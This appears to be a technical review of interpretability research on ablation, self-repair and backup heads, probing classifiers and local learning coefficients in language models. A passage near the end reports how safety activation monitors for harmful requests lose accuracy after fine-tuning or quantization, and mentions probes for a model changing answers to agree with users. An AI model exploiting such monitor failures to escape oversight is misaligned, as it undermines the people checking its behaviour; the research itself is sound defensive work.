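Ablating some sets of supposedly unimportant subcomponents together destroys the model's output, and random sampling alone would have given a much more reassuring picture. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but they don't think robustness should be complete, because a strong enough adversary can add up tiny amounts of noise from circuits that a prompt hardly uses. They suggest asking which ablations researchers are likely to perform in practice. This test seems reasonable for someone editing a model, but it leaves open how much robustness is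 needed to combine many explanations into one.

The rule does seem to prevent a problem common in other decomposition methods, which often split a general feature into many narrow ones when they have room for more. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in the online edition of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, report that the number of subcomponents in use stayed about the same when they varied the number available from half to four times the original. Training discourages spurious narrow subcomponents because they would interfere with each other when switched on together.

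Many subcomponents in the attention layers span several heads, so an apparent interaction between two heads may be a single operation divided between them. But the important subcomponents stay at full strength in every test, so training never includes the case where one is missing, which is the case that reveals backup heads.

### Scoring pairs for synergy and redundancy

Testing every combination is still possible for a small group. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) tested all 1,024 subsets of ten heads from the IOI circuit, which took about 21 minutes on one processor. In each run, some of the ten heads worked normally and the others gave their average outputs. The loss L was the negative logit difference.

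For two heads A and B, and a set C of other working heads, they compare the gain from adding both with the two separate gains:

Δ(C) = [L(C) − L(C ∪ {A, B})] − [L(C) − L(C ∪ {A})] − [L(C) − L(C ∪ {B})]

A positive value means that the heads help more together than separately (synergy), and a negative value means that their contributions overlap (redundancy). With ten heads, each pair has 256 possible sets C. The pair's synergy score is the largest positive Δ among them, and its redundancy score is the size of the most negative one. These are some of the average scores:

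| Heads | Number of pairs | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction with S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate-token with induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Induction with name mover | 3 | 0.201 | 0.203 |
| Name movers with each other | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |

Most interaction indices give each pair one signed number, so synergy and redundancy can cancel out. Induction heads and name movers show both synergy and redundancy when the two are scored separately, but subtracting redundancy from synergy gives −0.002, which would suggest no interaction. These scores are averages over three pairs, so they don't establish that any one pair is synergistic in some contexts and redundant in others.

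Aghilar and colleagues also say that heads with the same role are mostly redundant with each other. The scores don't support this for the name movers or the S-inhibition heads, since both groups have higher synergy than redundancy. For the S-inhibition heads, synergy is 0.200 and redundancy is 0.039.

A single number can also fail because an interaction involves more than two components. Aghilar and colleagues use a three-way XOR, whose output is 1 when an odd number of its three inputs are on. If the third input is random, knowing the other two, A and B, doesn't help predict the output, so a score computed from that pair alone is zero. If the third input is known, A and B together determine the output, but neither helps alone. Some standard indices score every pair zero here, while others give values of 1/4 or −1/4 because they divide the three-way interaction among the pairs. Aghilar and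 colleagues present this as an exact result for one circuit, and it doesn't prove that signed scores always fail.

Their alternative, the maximum, can catch an effect that occurs in few contexts and that an average would hide. But it can come from a single context out of 256, and measurement noise tends to inflate it. The scores also depend on which heads are allowed to vary. When Aghilar and colleagues extended the analysis to 26 heads, synergy among the same four S-inhibition heads fell from 0.200 to 0.148, while redundancy rose from 0.039 to 0.158.

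A head's measured effect also depends heavily on whether its own input is held fixed. Leaving head 9.9 active while the other nine were ablated made the loss slightly worse, by 0.052. In the denoising experiment described earlier, the same head had the largest effect, but its output came from a clean run. Here, it computed its output without guidance from the S-inhibition heads.

### Comparing cost and purpose

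Only the exhaustive test can rule out an interaction in its data, and only among the few heads it varies. The other methods leave most combinations untested.

| Method | Cost | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional co-ablation | About two runs per candidate head | Which heads matter more once this set is gone? |
| Component modeling | 50,000 to 200,000 random ablations in the tests above | How much does each component contribute on average when a given share of the others is missing? |
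| Optimal ablation | A separate optimization for each component | How much does the model lose if the replacement does as little harm as possible? |
| Parameter decomposition | Training a full set of subcomponents and a network to rate their importance | Which few parts of the weights are enough for this prompt, whichever others are ablated? |
| Synergy and redundancy scores | 1,024 runs for ten heads, doubling with each head added | How strongly can two heads reinforce or replace each other in any tested context? |

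## Why do other components appear to compensate?

In normal use a language model never loses an attention head, so it is odd that a model should be able to make up for a missing one. McGrath and colleagues remark that this ability looks like a waste of parameters. Researchers have proposed four kinds of explanation:

- Training taught the model to cope with missing parts.
- Later layers do whatever work earlier layers have left undone.
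- Ablation itself produces the effect, by forcing the model into a state that no input would cause.
- The components that seem to compensate were already opposing the ablated one.

### Robustness learned in training

Training with dropout discourages a network from relying on any single part, which would explain backup heads. If a second head can also copy "Mary", the model still predicts the name on training steps when dropout disrupts the first.

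The main evidence against the dropout explanation is the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, which shows self-repair even though it was trained without dropout or the related methods that skip whole layers. This shows that self-repair can arise without dropout. McGrath and colleagues go further and conclude that they have disproved the explanation, but dropout may still have contributed to self-repair in GPT-2. Testing that would require training the same model with and without dropout. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, one source of self-repair, in models trained without dropout.

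McGrath and colleagues suggest that training itself might damage components. Gradient descent changes all the weights at every step, and some steps could break a component that was working. If this happened often enough, training would favor networks that tolerate such failures, even though that tolerance has no use after training. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is a conjecture.

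A network can also become robust to damage that was absent from its training data. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small attention-only transformers on intact number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. When they then corrupted some of the numbers, the models often still predicted the next one correctly. Accuracy fell to 50% when 40% of the numbers were corrupted. After further training on moderately corrupted sequences, it didn't fall that far until 90% were corrupted. This is only indirect evidence about self-repair, because Garg and Beck damaged the inputs, not the components.

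### Work left for later layers

Rushing and Nanda discuss a hypothesis called iterative inference, in which each layer improves a provisional prediction in the residual stream. Suppose an early component adds a signal that a name needs copying. The first head able to respond copies the name and adds a second signal that the copying is done. If a researcher ablates that head, the first signal remains but the second is missing, so a later head copies the name without anything in the model having to detect damage.

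Rushing and Nanda give several pieces of evidence for this. On ordinary text, the backup heads from the IOI task sometimes copy names even when the model is intact. They also began copying names when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

In another test, they added a head's own output to its input and ran the model again. Head 21.1 of GPT-2 Medium then contributed less to the right token, in proportion to the amount added. The hypothesis predicts this if the head's output includes a "done" signal. But other heads contributed more when given their own output, and some showed both effects.

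The hypothesis fits some circuits poorly. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI task depend on several earlier steps, and it is hard to see how every layer could repeat such a process. Rushing and Nanda suggest that a job may be too complex or too basic for several layers to share.

Gupta and colleagues tested what triggers backup heads when other heads are ablated. They studied retrieval heads, which, like name movers, attend to the right name in an IOI prompt and raise its logit. In Pythia models, ablating these heads made the backup heads contribute more. But when Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output only from the backup heads' input, the backup heads' contributions hardly changed or fell slightly. The backup heads therefore do not respond simply to the absence of a direct signal from the retrieval heads. A signal could still reach them through other components, so this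 result counts against only the simplest version of iterative inference.

### Side effects of ablation

Ablation can create combinations of activations that no input would produce. Training did not shape the model's response to them, so what looks like repair may be an accident. Rushing and Nanda initially assumed that models were repairing themselves deliberately. They became more cautious after finding that the final normalization offsets perhaps 30% of a head's direct effect without any component reacting. They suspect that other cases of self-repair may be equally uninteresting, and they recommend either freezing the normalization's divisor or avoiding zero ablation.

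Self-repair can occur without removing a head's output, so it isn't only a side effect of deletion. Gupta and colleagues rounded the attention weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit numbers, a crude form of quantization, which is a common way to compress models. The heads kept running but worked less well. Their combined direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54, so the rest of the model offset about two thirds of the loss. The rounding was deliberately worse than a developer would use.

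Ahmad and colleagues found compensation with a different kind of mild intervention. They gave a neuron the value it takes on a closely matched prompt. That value was natural, but its combination with the other activations may not have been, so a weaker form of the artifact explanation is still possible.

Their data also rule out normalization as the main cause in that experiment. Rescaling multiplies a component's contribution by a positive number, so it can't change the contribution's sign, yet the sign changed for several neurons. This is compatible with the 30% figure, because deleting an output usually shrinks the residual stream, while swapping a value may not.

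### Copy suppression

A component that opposes another in the intact model is a counterweight. Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small is the best-understood example. McDougall and colleagues showed from the weights how it suppresses repeated words:

1. The head attends to the word that the model is about to predict. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, a prediction of a token matches that same token more strongly than any other.
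2. The head then lowers the logit of the word it attends to. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token is among the ten whose logits fall most.

McDougall and colleagues next removed everything the head does except these two operations. The two operations alone accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions for ordinary text.

This head is useful even when nothing is damaged, because it stops the model from being too confident that a word will repeat. The apparent repair after the name movers are ablated is a by-product of a job the head always does, so there is no waste of parameters to explain. But McDougall and colleagues don't know why models develop such heads, and the two negative name movers account for only 39% of the repair.

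### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that counterweights explain self-repair much more generally. In their main experiment, they prompt four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to classify statements as true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact it asserts. The score is the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's tokens. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, account for 53% to 57% of the total score.

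They treat every intervention on a core neuron as a dose of its true-or-false signal. Let a be the neuron's activation on the prompt, a′ its activation on the partner prompt, and m the midpoint between them. Setting the activation to v gives a dose of

λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

The dose is 1 in the intact model, 0 at the midpoint (where the signal is gone), and −1 at the partner's value (where the signal is reversed).

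Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and −1 on its false partner. The midpoint is 1, so zero ablation gives a dose of 2(0 − 1)/4 = −0.5. The ablation removes the "true" signal and inserts a weak "false" one. If the two activations were 5 and 1, zero ablation would give a dose of −1.5, a stronger "false" signal than the −1 that the false statement itself produces.

Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the reference prompts are balanced between true and false, but the dose had a magnitude of 5.1 on one of the pairs tested. Resample ablation from a balanced set gives a dose near 1 or −1, depending on which kind of prompt the replacement comes from. Ahmad and colleagues think these differences in dose explain some of the noise in earlier measurements of self-repair.

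They set the core to several doses and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the score. To do this, they replaced the direction's activation with its value on the partner prompt, where the core had the mirror-image setting, and recorded how far the score fell. For doses between −1 and 1, they propose a simple law:

contribution = own part + slope × dose

The own part comes from information that reaches the direction without passing through the core. A direction with a negative slope contributes more as the core's signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight, and they call a direction with a positive slope a relay because it passes the core's signal on.

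For one neuron in the last layer of Mistral, the own part is about −0.39 and the slope about −0.40. The law gives these contributions:

- at dose 1, −0.39 − 0.40 = −0.79
- at dose 0, −0.39
- at dose −1, −0.39 + 0.40 = 0.01

Averaged over true and false statements, the neuron's measured contribution was −0.76 at dose 1 and 0.04 at dose −1, so removing the core's signal raises it by about 0.40 logits. The neuron opposed the right answer before the intervention, and the same two numbers describe it at every dose. But to a researcher who compared only the intact and ablated models, it would appear to have compensated for the loss.

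Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero (52 negative and 16 positive). Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at these new doses, depending on the model. If a component switched on only after serious damage, its response would stay flat at first and then jump. The typical response was much smoother than that.

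The weights alone partly predict the size of a slope. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the direction the core writes in matches the directions each later component reads from. The rank correlation between this match and the slope's size was 0.55 to 0.82. The match doesn't predict the slope's sign, and it predicts a direction's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope's size.

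The experiment covers one task and one token position. Ahmad and colleagues also chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "fake", so the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about language models in general. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses level off and the law no longer holds.

Even within the natural range, a straight line only approximates the response. Interpolating between the measured points on either side of a held-out dose predicted the response at that dose with about a quarter of the straight line's squared error, and a curve through the three fitted points had even lower error. The evidence that the response is gradual is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is exactly linear.

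### Does the dose law explain backup heads?

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.886, and the next steepest was −0.127. They conclude that the backup behavior Wang and colleagues reported is the release of a connection already active in the intact model.

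The slopes don't fully support that conclusion. Heads 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 are the backups that behave most like name movers. The slopes for 10.1 and 10.6 were indistinguishable from zero, and the slope for 10.10 was only −0.018. Heads 11.2 and 10.2 had the largest slopes among the backups, but they behave differently from name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising effects depended most on the name movers for these same two heads. The law therefore describes head 10.7 well but is of little use for describing the backups most similar to name movers.

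A negative slope also doesn't show that a component worked against the right answer in the intact model. Head 10.0 has a negative slope even though it is a name mover. One attention direction in Mistral has an own part of 0.30 and a slope of −0.08, so it contributes 0.22 in the intact model and 0.30 when the core's signal is gone. It already helps in the intact model and, like a backup, helps more after the damage.

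In Gong and colleagues' toy example of a dormant backup, the answer is q + (1 − q)b, where q is the output of the main heads and b, the backup's output, is 1. Ablating the backup lowers the answer from 1 to q, so its contribution is 1 − q. If we treat q as the dose and let it vary between 0 and 1, this contribution is a straight line with an own part of 1 and a slope of −1. Ahmad and colleagues would classify the backup as a counterweight, although it contributes nothing in the intact model.

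They acknowledge that their results don't rule out components that are almost unconnected to the core in the intact model and become active only after an ablation. Their selection could easily miss such a component, since it may look irrelevant before the ablation.

Head 11.10, the other negative name mover, is the only clear exception to the law among the ten heads. Its contribution fell and then rose as the dose decreased. When Ahmad and colleagues changed head 10.7 along with the core, 11.10's response became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled. Even a slope is therefore a conditional effect, since this one depends on whether head 10.7 can respond to the change in the core.

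### Separating release from growth

Gupta and colleagues divide self-repair on the IOI task into three parts:

loss at the output = lost direct contribution − release − growth − normalization

Release is the reduction in suppression by copy-suppression heads. Growth is the net change in the direct contributions of all MLP layers and all other undamaged heads. Normalization is the change in the final divisor.

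Ablating ten retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL triggered self-repair that offset 0.97 logits of the drop in logit difference. Growth accounted for 0.51 and release for 0.32, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization. The copy-suppression heads lowered the logit difference by only 0.41 in the intact model, so they could not have accounted for the whole 0.97 even if they had stopped suppressing entirely.

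The two studies define their categories differently, so this result is not direct evidence against the claim that self-repair is mostly release. The compression study counts only heads that pass a test for copy suppression toward release. If an MLP neuron opposed the right answer and now opposes it less, the change counts as growth, as it would for the Mistral neuron in the worked example. The 0.51 may therefore include many counterweights, and it doesn't show that dormant components became active.

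The split also changes when researchers freeze some of the reacting components. In Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues removed about 0.8 logits of direct contribution, then froze the heads whose contributions had grown most, using their outputs from the intact run. In another run, they also froze the copy-suppression heads. The table's values are in logits, and a negative loss means that the damaged model did better than the intact one.

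| Pythia model | Lost direct contribution | Release | Net growth of other heads | Loss, all heads free | Loss, growing heads frozen | Loss, suppressors frozen too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.226 | −0.125 | 0.815 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

In the 1B model, release seems to play no part when all the heads are free. But freezing only the head with the most growth barely increased the loss, probably because the suppressors relaxed once that head could no longer grow. Freezing the suppressors too brought the loss to 0.815. A release score of −0.045 therefore doesn't mean that the suppressors are unable to compensate.

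The 12B model shows a different problem with net scores. Its other heads grew by only 0.071 in total, yet freezing the 34 heads that had grown most increased the loss by about 0.30. Some heads probably grew while others shrank, and freezing a head also changes what later components do.

Gupta and colleagues use the release term to explain why larger models recover less. The copy-suppression heads lower the logit difference by about 1.1 logits in the intact 410M model but by only 0.2 in the 12B model, so the larger model has much less suppression to release. In the four smaller models, the logit difference rises above its final value in the middle layers and then falls. Gupta and colleagues suggest that suppression develops to correct this overshoot.

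If later layers correct overconfident predictions, iterative inference and counterweights are partly the same explanation, since a layer that makes such a correction is acting as a counterweight. The evidence is a loose association between overshoot and suppression during training, and the overshoot disappears when the correct name is scored against the whole vocabulary rather than against the other name.

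### Which observations tell them apart?

A before-and-after ablation can show that a component's contribution rose, but not why. Three further measurements help:

| Measurement | If the component was already opposing | If it becomes active after damage |
|---|---|---|
| Its contribution in the intact model | Negative | Near zero |
| Its response to slight weakening of the damaged part | A small rise | None for a switch; a small rise for a gradual backup |
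| Its contribution once the damaged part's signal is gone | Still negative, or zero | Positive |

The last row applies only to interventions that remove the signal. If the intervention reverses the signal, a counterweight can support the right answer just by continuing to oppose the core. In Gemma, one neuron's contribution on true statements is −1.42 in the intact model and 0.47 when the signal is reversed (a dose of −1), so the neuron looks recruited. But when the signal is only removed (a dose of 0), the fitted value is still −0.33, so the neuron behaves as a counterweight.

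These measurements show that some self-repair comes from components that were already opposing the answer, such as head 10.7 and the neurons in the dose study. The studies conflict over whether the backup heads in the IOI task were also opposing it. Ahmad and colleagues say that they were, but known suppressors supply only 39% of the repair in GPT-2 small and a third of it in GPT-2 XL. To settle this, researchers would need to weaken the retrieval heads in small steps and track each component behind the remaining repair, including its contribution before any damage.

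## What does a probe on a frozen network show?

A linear probe is a simple kind of probing classifier. To train one, a researcher runs many inputs through the frozen network, stores one layer's activation vector h for each, and labels each input by whether it has some property, such as being a noun. Training finds weights w and an offset b that make the score w · h + b high for inputs with the property and low for the rest. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new inputs.

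Even a perfectly accurate probe does not show whether other parts of the network carry the same information, or whether the network uses it. According to Barez and colleagues, probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, and the best-known tests of these two questions followed soon after.

### The same bit in two components

Suppose a bit z is 0 for half of the inputs and 1 for the other half, and components A and B both output z. Guessing z is right 50% of the time. A probe that reads A, B, or both is right 100% of the time, so B adds no information about z to a probe that already reads A.

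The opposite can happen too. Let r be a second random bit, independent of z, and let A output r and B output z + r.

| Outputs | Probe on A | Probe on B | Probe on both | What A adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = z, B = z | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| A = r, B = z + r | 50% | 75% | 100% | 25 points |

In the second case, B's output determines z when it is 0 or 2, but an output of 1 is ambiguous. A's output alone gives no information about z, but subtracting it from B's output gives z exactly.

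None of these scores depends on what the network does with A and B. Suppose both components output z. If the network's answer copies A, B has no influence on the answer despite its perfect probe score. If A and B instead form an OR circuit, ablating either one alone doesn't change the answer. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) calls this overdetermination and warns that standard interventions systematically miss such causes.

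### What a layer adds to a baseline

Conditional probing measures how much a layer adds to a baseline B. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, define it as

conditional probing performance = Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0])

where φ(X) is the layer's activation on input X, the brackets join two vectors end to end, and Perf is the performance of a probe trained on the result. The zeros only fill the space where the activation would be.

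The older comparison, Perf(φ(X)) − Perf(B), penalizes a layer for lacking what the baseline already has. In the second row of the table, with A as the layer and B as the baseline, it gives 50 − 75 = −25 points, while conditional probing gives 100 − 75 = 25 points.

If Perf is the negative of the probe's average log loss, the conditional score estimates

I_V(φ(X) → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ(X))

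where Y is the property and H_V is the lowest average log loss that any probe of type V can reach with the stated inputs. The type of probe matters because each layer is a function of the input text. A layer can't contain information that the text lacks, but it can put information into a form that a linear classifier can read.

Hewitt and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a 12-layer language model, using each word's embedding (its vector before the network has processed any context) as the baseline. By the older comparison, part-of-speech information faded in the later layers. By the conditional measure, only the information already available in the embedding faded, and the information that depends on context remained readable much deeper into the network. In ELMo, an earlier model, the older comparison fell from 0.20 to 0.16 bits between the two context-sensitive layers, while the conditional measure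 fell only from 0.22 to 0.20 bits.

These results still don't show that the information is in only one layer. To find out whether layer 8 adds anything to layer 7, a researcher would have to use layer 7 as the baseline.

### Removing what the probe reads

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activations. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied it to BERT, a 2018 model trained to fill in missing words:

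1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Project the activations so that they no longer vary along the directions the probe reads.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the resulting activations on and measure how well the model predicts words.

The control was to remove the same number of random directions. The table shows results at BERT's last layer, with the words visible in the input. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

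| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe can detect the start of a phrase well, but removing that information did not hurt the network's performance. This result applies only to the last step, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the information. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random dimensions did nearly as much damage.

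Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for word prediction. The lack of correlation is weak evidence on its own, because they tested only six properties and removed very different numbers of directions for each. The contrast between part of speech and phrase starts is more convincing.

When a researcher removes a property from a middle layer, the later layers can react, as they can to any ablation. Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from each of BERT's first seven layers, one at a time, and trained new probes on the layers above. These probes came within 5.7 to 12.7 points of normal accuracy. The procedure removes only what a linear probe can detect, so later layers may recover a word's part of speech from what remains in the activations.

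*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports an even faster recovery in a transformer for astronomical data. A probe for a measure of spatial extent had an R² (the share of variance it explains) of 0.903, and erasing one direction reduced this to about 0. After the next attention sublayer, a new probe reached 0.909, compared with 0.912 without the erasure. The experiment doesn't show whether the model rebuilt the same representation or formed a different one.

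If removing a property has little effect on the output, the model may not use it, or later layers may have recovered it, as in self-repair. The removal may also have been incomplete. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns that ablating a single probe direction doesn't remove what the probe read, and recommends fitting a new probe to the ablated activations before interpreting the result. Fitting probes to later layers too would help detect recovery.

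### When the probe and the model read different copies

Redundancy can also hide a property that the model uses. In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) imagine an activation vector made of two identical copies of a sentence's grammatical structure. The model uses the first copy, but a probe may learn to use only the second. If a researcher edits the activation until the probe predicts a different structure, only the second copy changes, and the model's output stays the same. The researcher may then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use grammatical structure.

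BERT's activations contain such redundancy. Tucker and colleagues estimated how much information each half of its 768-number vector holds about a word's depth in the sentence's parse tree. The first half held 2.2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the second half 2.6 and the whole vector 2.7. The first half therefore adds only about 0.1 nats to what the second half already holds.

Their solution, the dropout probe, hides a random part of the activation from the probe at each training step, so the probe learns to use every copy. They tested it on a version of BERT trained to answer questions, using ambiguous sentences such as "The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope?" Edits made with dropout probes had much larger effects on the answers than edits made with ordinary probes, whose effects were small or erratic.

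Larger edits could simply do more damage, but damage alone would not explain why the model's answers improved on a set of 288 difficult prompts when Tucker and colleagues used the probes to insert the correct grammatical structure. The method also doesn't always find an effect. In two versions of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, no edit shifted the predicted probabilities by more than 1%.

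### Probe directions in newer models

More recent studies also find that a probe's direction need not be the one the model uses. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) classified three kinds of failure by medical language models, using both trained probes and directions computed from contrasting examples. The two methods were almost equally accurate (51.2% and 51.5%), even though their directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.23 to 0.54.

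One reason for such differences is that a probe has to ignore everything else in the activation. Suppose the property of interest adds (1, 10) to a two-number activation, and an unrelated property adds (0, 10). A probe that reads only the first number detects the property of interest perfectly, but its direction, (1, 0), is about 84 degrees away from (1, 10), the direction in which the model writes that property. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the two directions can be almost perpendicular in general, unless the lengths of both vectors are restricted.

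In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a probe that uses the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B to detect whether statements are true. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of outputs. Ablating an equal number that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%.

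Even a direction that affects behavior may not have the role its label suggests. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a 160-million-parameter model at a stage of training when it chooses the right answer less often than chance. A probe could detect whether a name was repeated, and the researchers tested whether this signal caused the errors. If it did, subtracting its direction should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell from 0.317 to 0.290 when they subtracted the direction once, and to 0.230 when they subtracted four times as much.

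### When the network is no longer frozen

A probe's weights fit the activations of one version of a network. Suppose a model represents z as (z, 0), and further training changes this to (0, z). A probe that reads the first number would then perform at chance, although a newly trained probe would score 100%.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how often this happens with safety probes, such as ones that detect harmful requests or personal information. Duan trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, updated the models, and applied the old probes unchanged. After LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices, AUC (where 0.5 is chance) fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases, and in 54% when the model was also quantized. After quantization alone, it fell that much in only 1 to 3% of cases.

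The information mostly survived. In 42 cases that Duan checked, retraining the probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. A map from new activations to old ones, fitted without labels, recovered at least half of the loss in all 111 failing cases tested. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found a more extreme case in models still in training, where probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. A similar map restored them fully, but a map that could only rotate the activations recovered about half of the loss.

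Other probes keep working after large changes to the network. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them to eight successors, four chat models and four models trained on another model's reasoning. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUC on the main test changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. After a 30-degree rotation, 87% of the separation remains along the old direction, which can be enough to keep the prompts in nearly the same order.

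The choice of property may explain part of the disagreement. Tsatsos used XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording. Duan's most stable probes were also for XSTest, with large drops in 8% of cases, compared with 57% for personal information.

The position the probe reads may also matter. Duan read the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, whereas Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the raw text. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared how well base models and their post-trained assistant versions judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Laubrock measured performance by d′, which is 0 at chance and negative if the judgments tend to be reversed. When moved between versions, probes on the text itself lost at most 0.15 d′ on average. Probes at the position where the model produces its answer lost 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network.

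Laubrock's study also shows that a probe can succeed even when the model answers poorly. Probes on short chat messages had a median d′ of 1.35, while the answers of the post-trained Qwen3 8B scored −0.80. A classifier using only word frequencies scored 1.73, so the information was not unique to the model's activations. In another task, judging whether negated statements were true, probes scored near their maximum both before and after post-training. Several base models answered poorly until post-training corrected them, a change that the probe scores alone would not have revealed.

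Some probes predict what the model itself will do, and for these, further training can change the correct labels as well as the activations. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) moved probes between models by fitting a rotation to 600 unlabeled sentences. For several properties of the prompt, the moved probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance performance. But when one type of probe predicted whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user, moving it lowered AUC from 0.82 to 0.62. Part of that loss arose because the models changed their answers on different prompts, and no realignment of the activations could have recovered that part.

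## What does a component's complexity mean when other weights are frozen?

One way to study a component is to make small changes to its weights and see how large the changes can get before the model's loss rises. Researchers usually keep all the other weights at their trained values. In this sense, a component is simple if its weights can move far in many directions, because the data constrain them little, and complex if almost any change raises the loss.

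### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that deals with models in which many different weight settings give the same predictions. Consider all the settings near the trained one whose loss is within t of the trained loss. They fill a certain volume, V(t), which shrinks as t does. The LLC, written λ, measures how fast:

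λ = −lim log₂ [V(t/2) / V(t)] as t → 0

λ is 1 if halving t halves the volume, and 2 if halving t cuts the volume to a quarter. λ is also the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting whose loss is half as far above the trained loss.

Suppose a model has one weight w and its loss is w². The values of w with loss at most t run from −√t to √t, a length of 2√t. Halving t divides this length by √2, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, which is flatter near zero, λ is 1/4. If the loss doesn't depend on w, the length doesn't change with t and λ is 0. If a model has d weights and its loss rises quadratically in every direction from the minimum, λ is d/2. Each direction in which the loss stays constant instead lowers λ.

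So λ depends on the number of constraints but not on their strength. The allowed interval is ten times shorter with a loss of 100w² than with w², but in both cases halving t divides its length by √2. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which λ is always 1/2, although the effect of ablating the component can be arbitrarily small or large.

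Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) moves the weights in small random steps that favor low loss, with a pull back toward the trained values. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss over the samples − trained loss)

where nβ sets how strongly the sampler avoids high loss. For a quadratic loss without the pull, each constrained direction raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ), so it adds 1/2 to the estimate, as it should.

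### Letting only one head vary

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* applies the same definition to part of a network. Let v be the weights of one component and u all the others, with trained values v* and u*. The weight-refined LLC replaces V(t) with

V_C(t) = volume of the settings v near v* for which |loss(u*, v) − loss(u*, v*)| < t

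In practice, the sampler takes the same random steps but moves only the component's weights.

The researchers studied a transformer with about 3 million weights, two layers of eight attention heads each, and no MLP layers. They estimated each head's score at many points during the model's 50,000 training steps, which gave 16 curves. Separately, they classified the heads by where each one attended and by which tokens the model predicted worse after they ablated it. They found two previous-token heads, one head that attends to the current token, two induction heads and eleven "multigram" heads, which memorize common sequences such as "prevent … from".

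The 16 curves started out similar but diverged. Heads of the same type tended to have curves of the same shape, and clustering algorithms given only the curves largely reproduced the types. In the second layer, heads with higher scores had memorized more sequences, while induction heads and heads that match brackets had lower scores. This fits the idea that the score reflects how long a description of the head would have to be.

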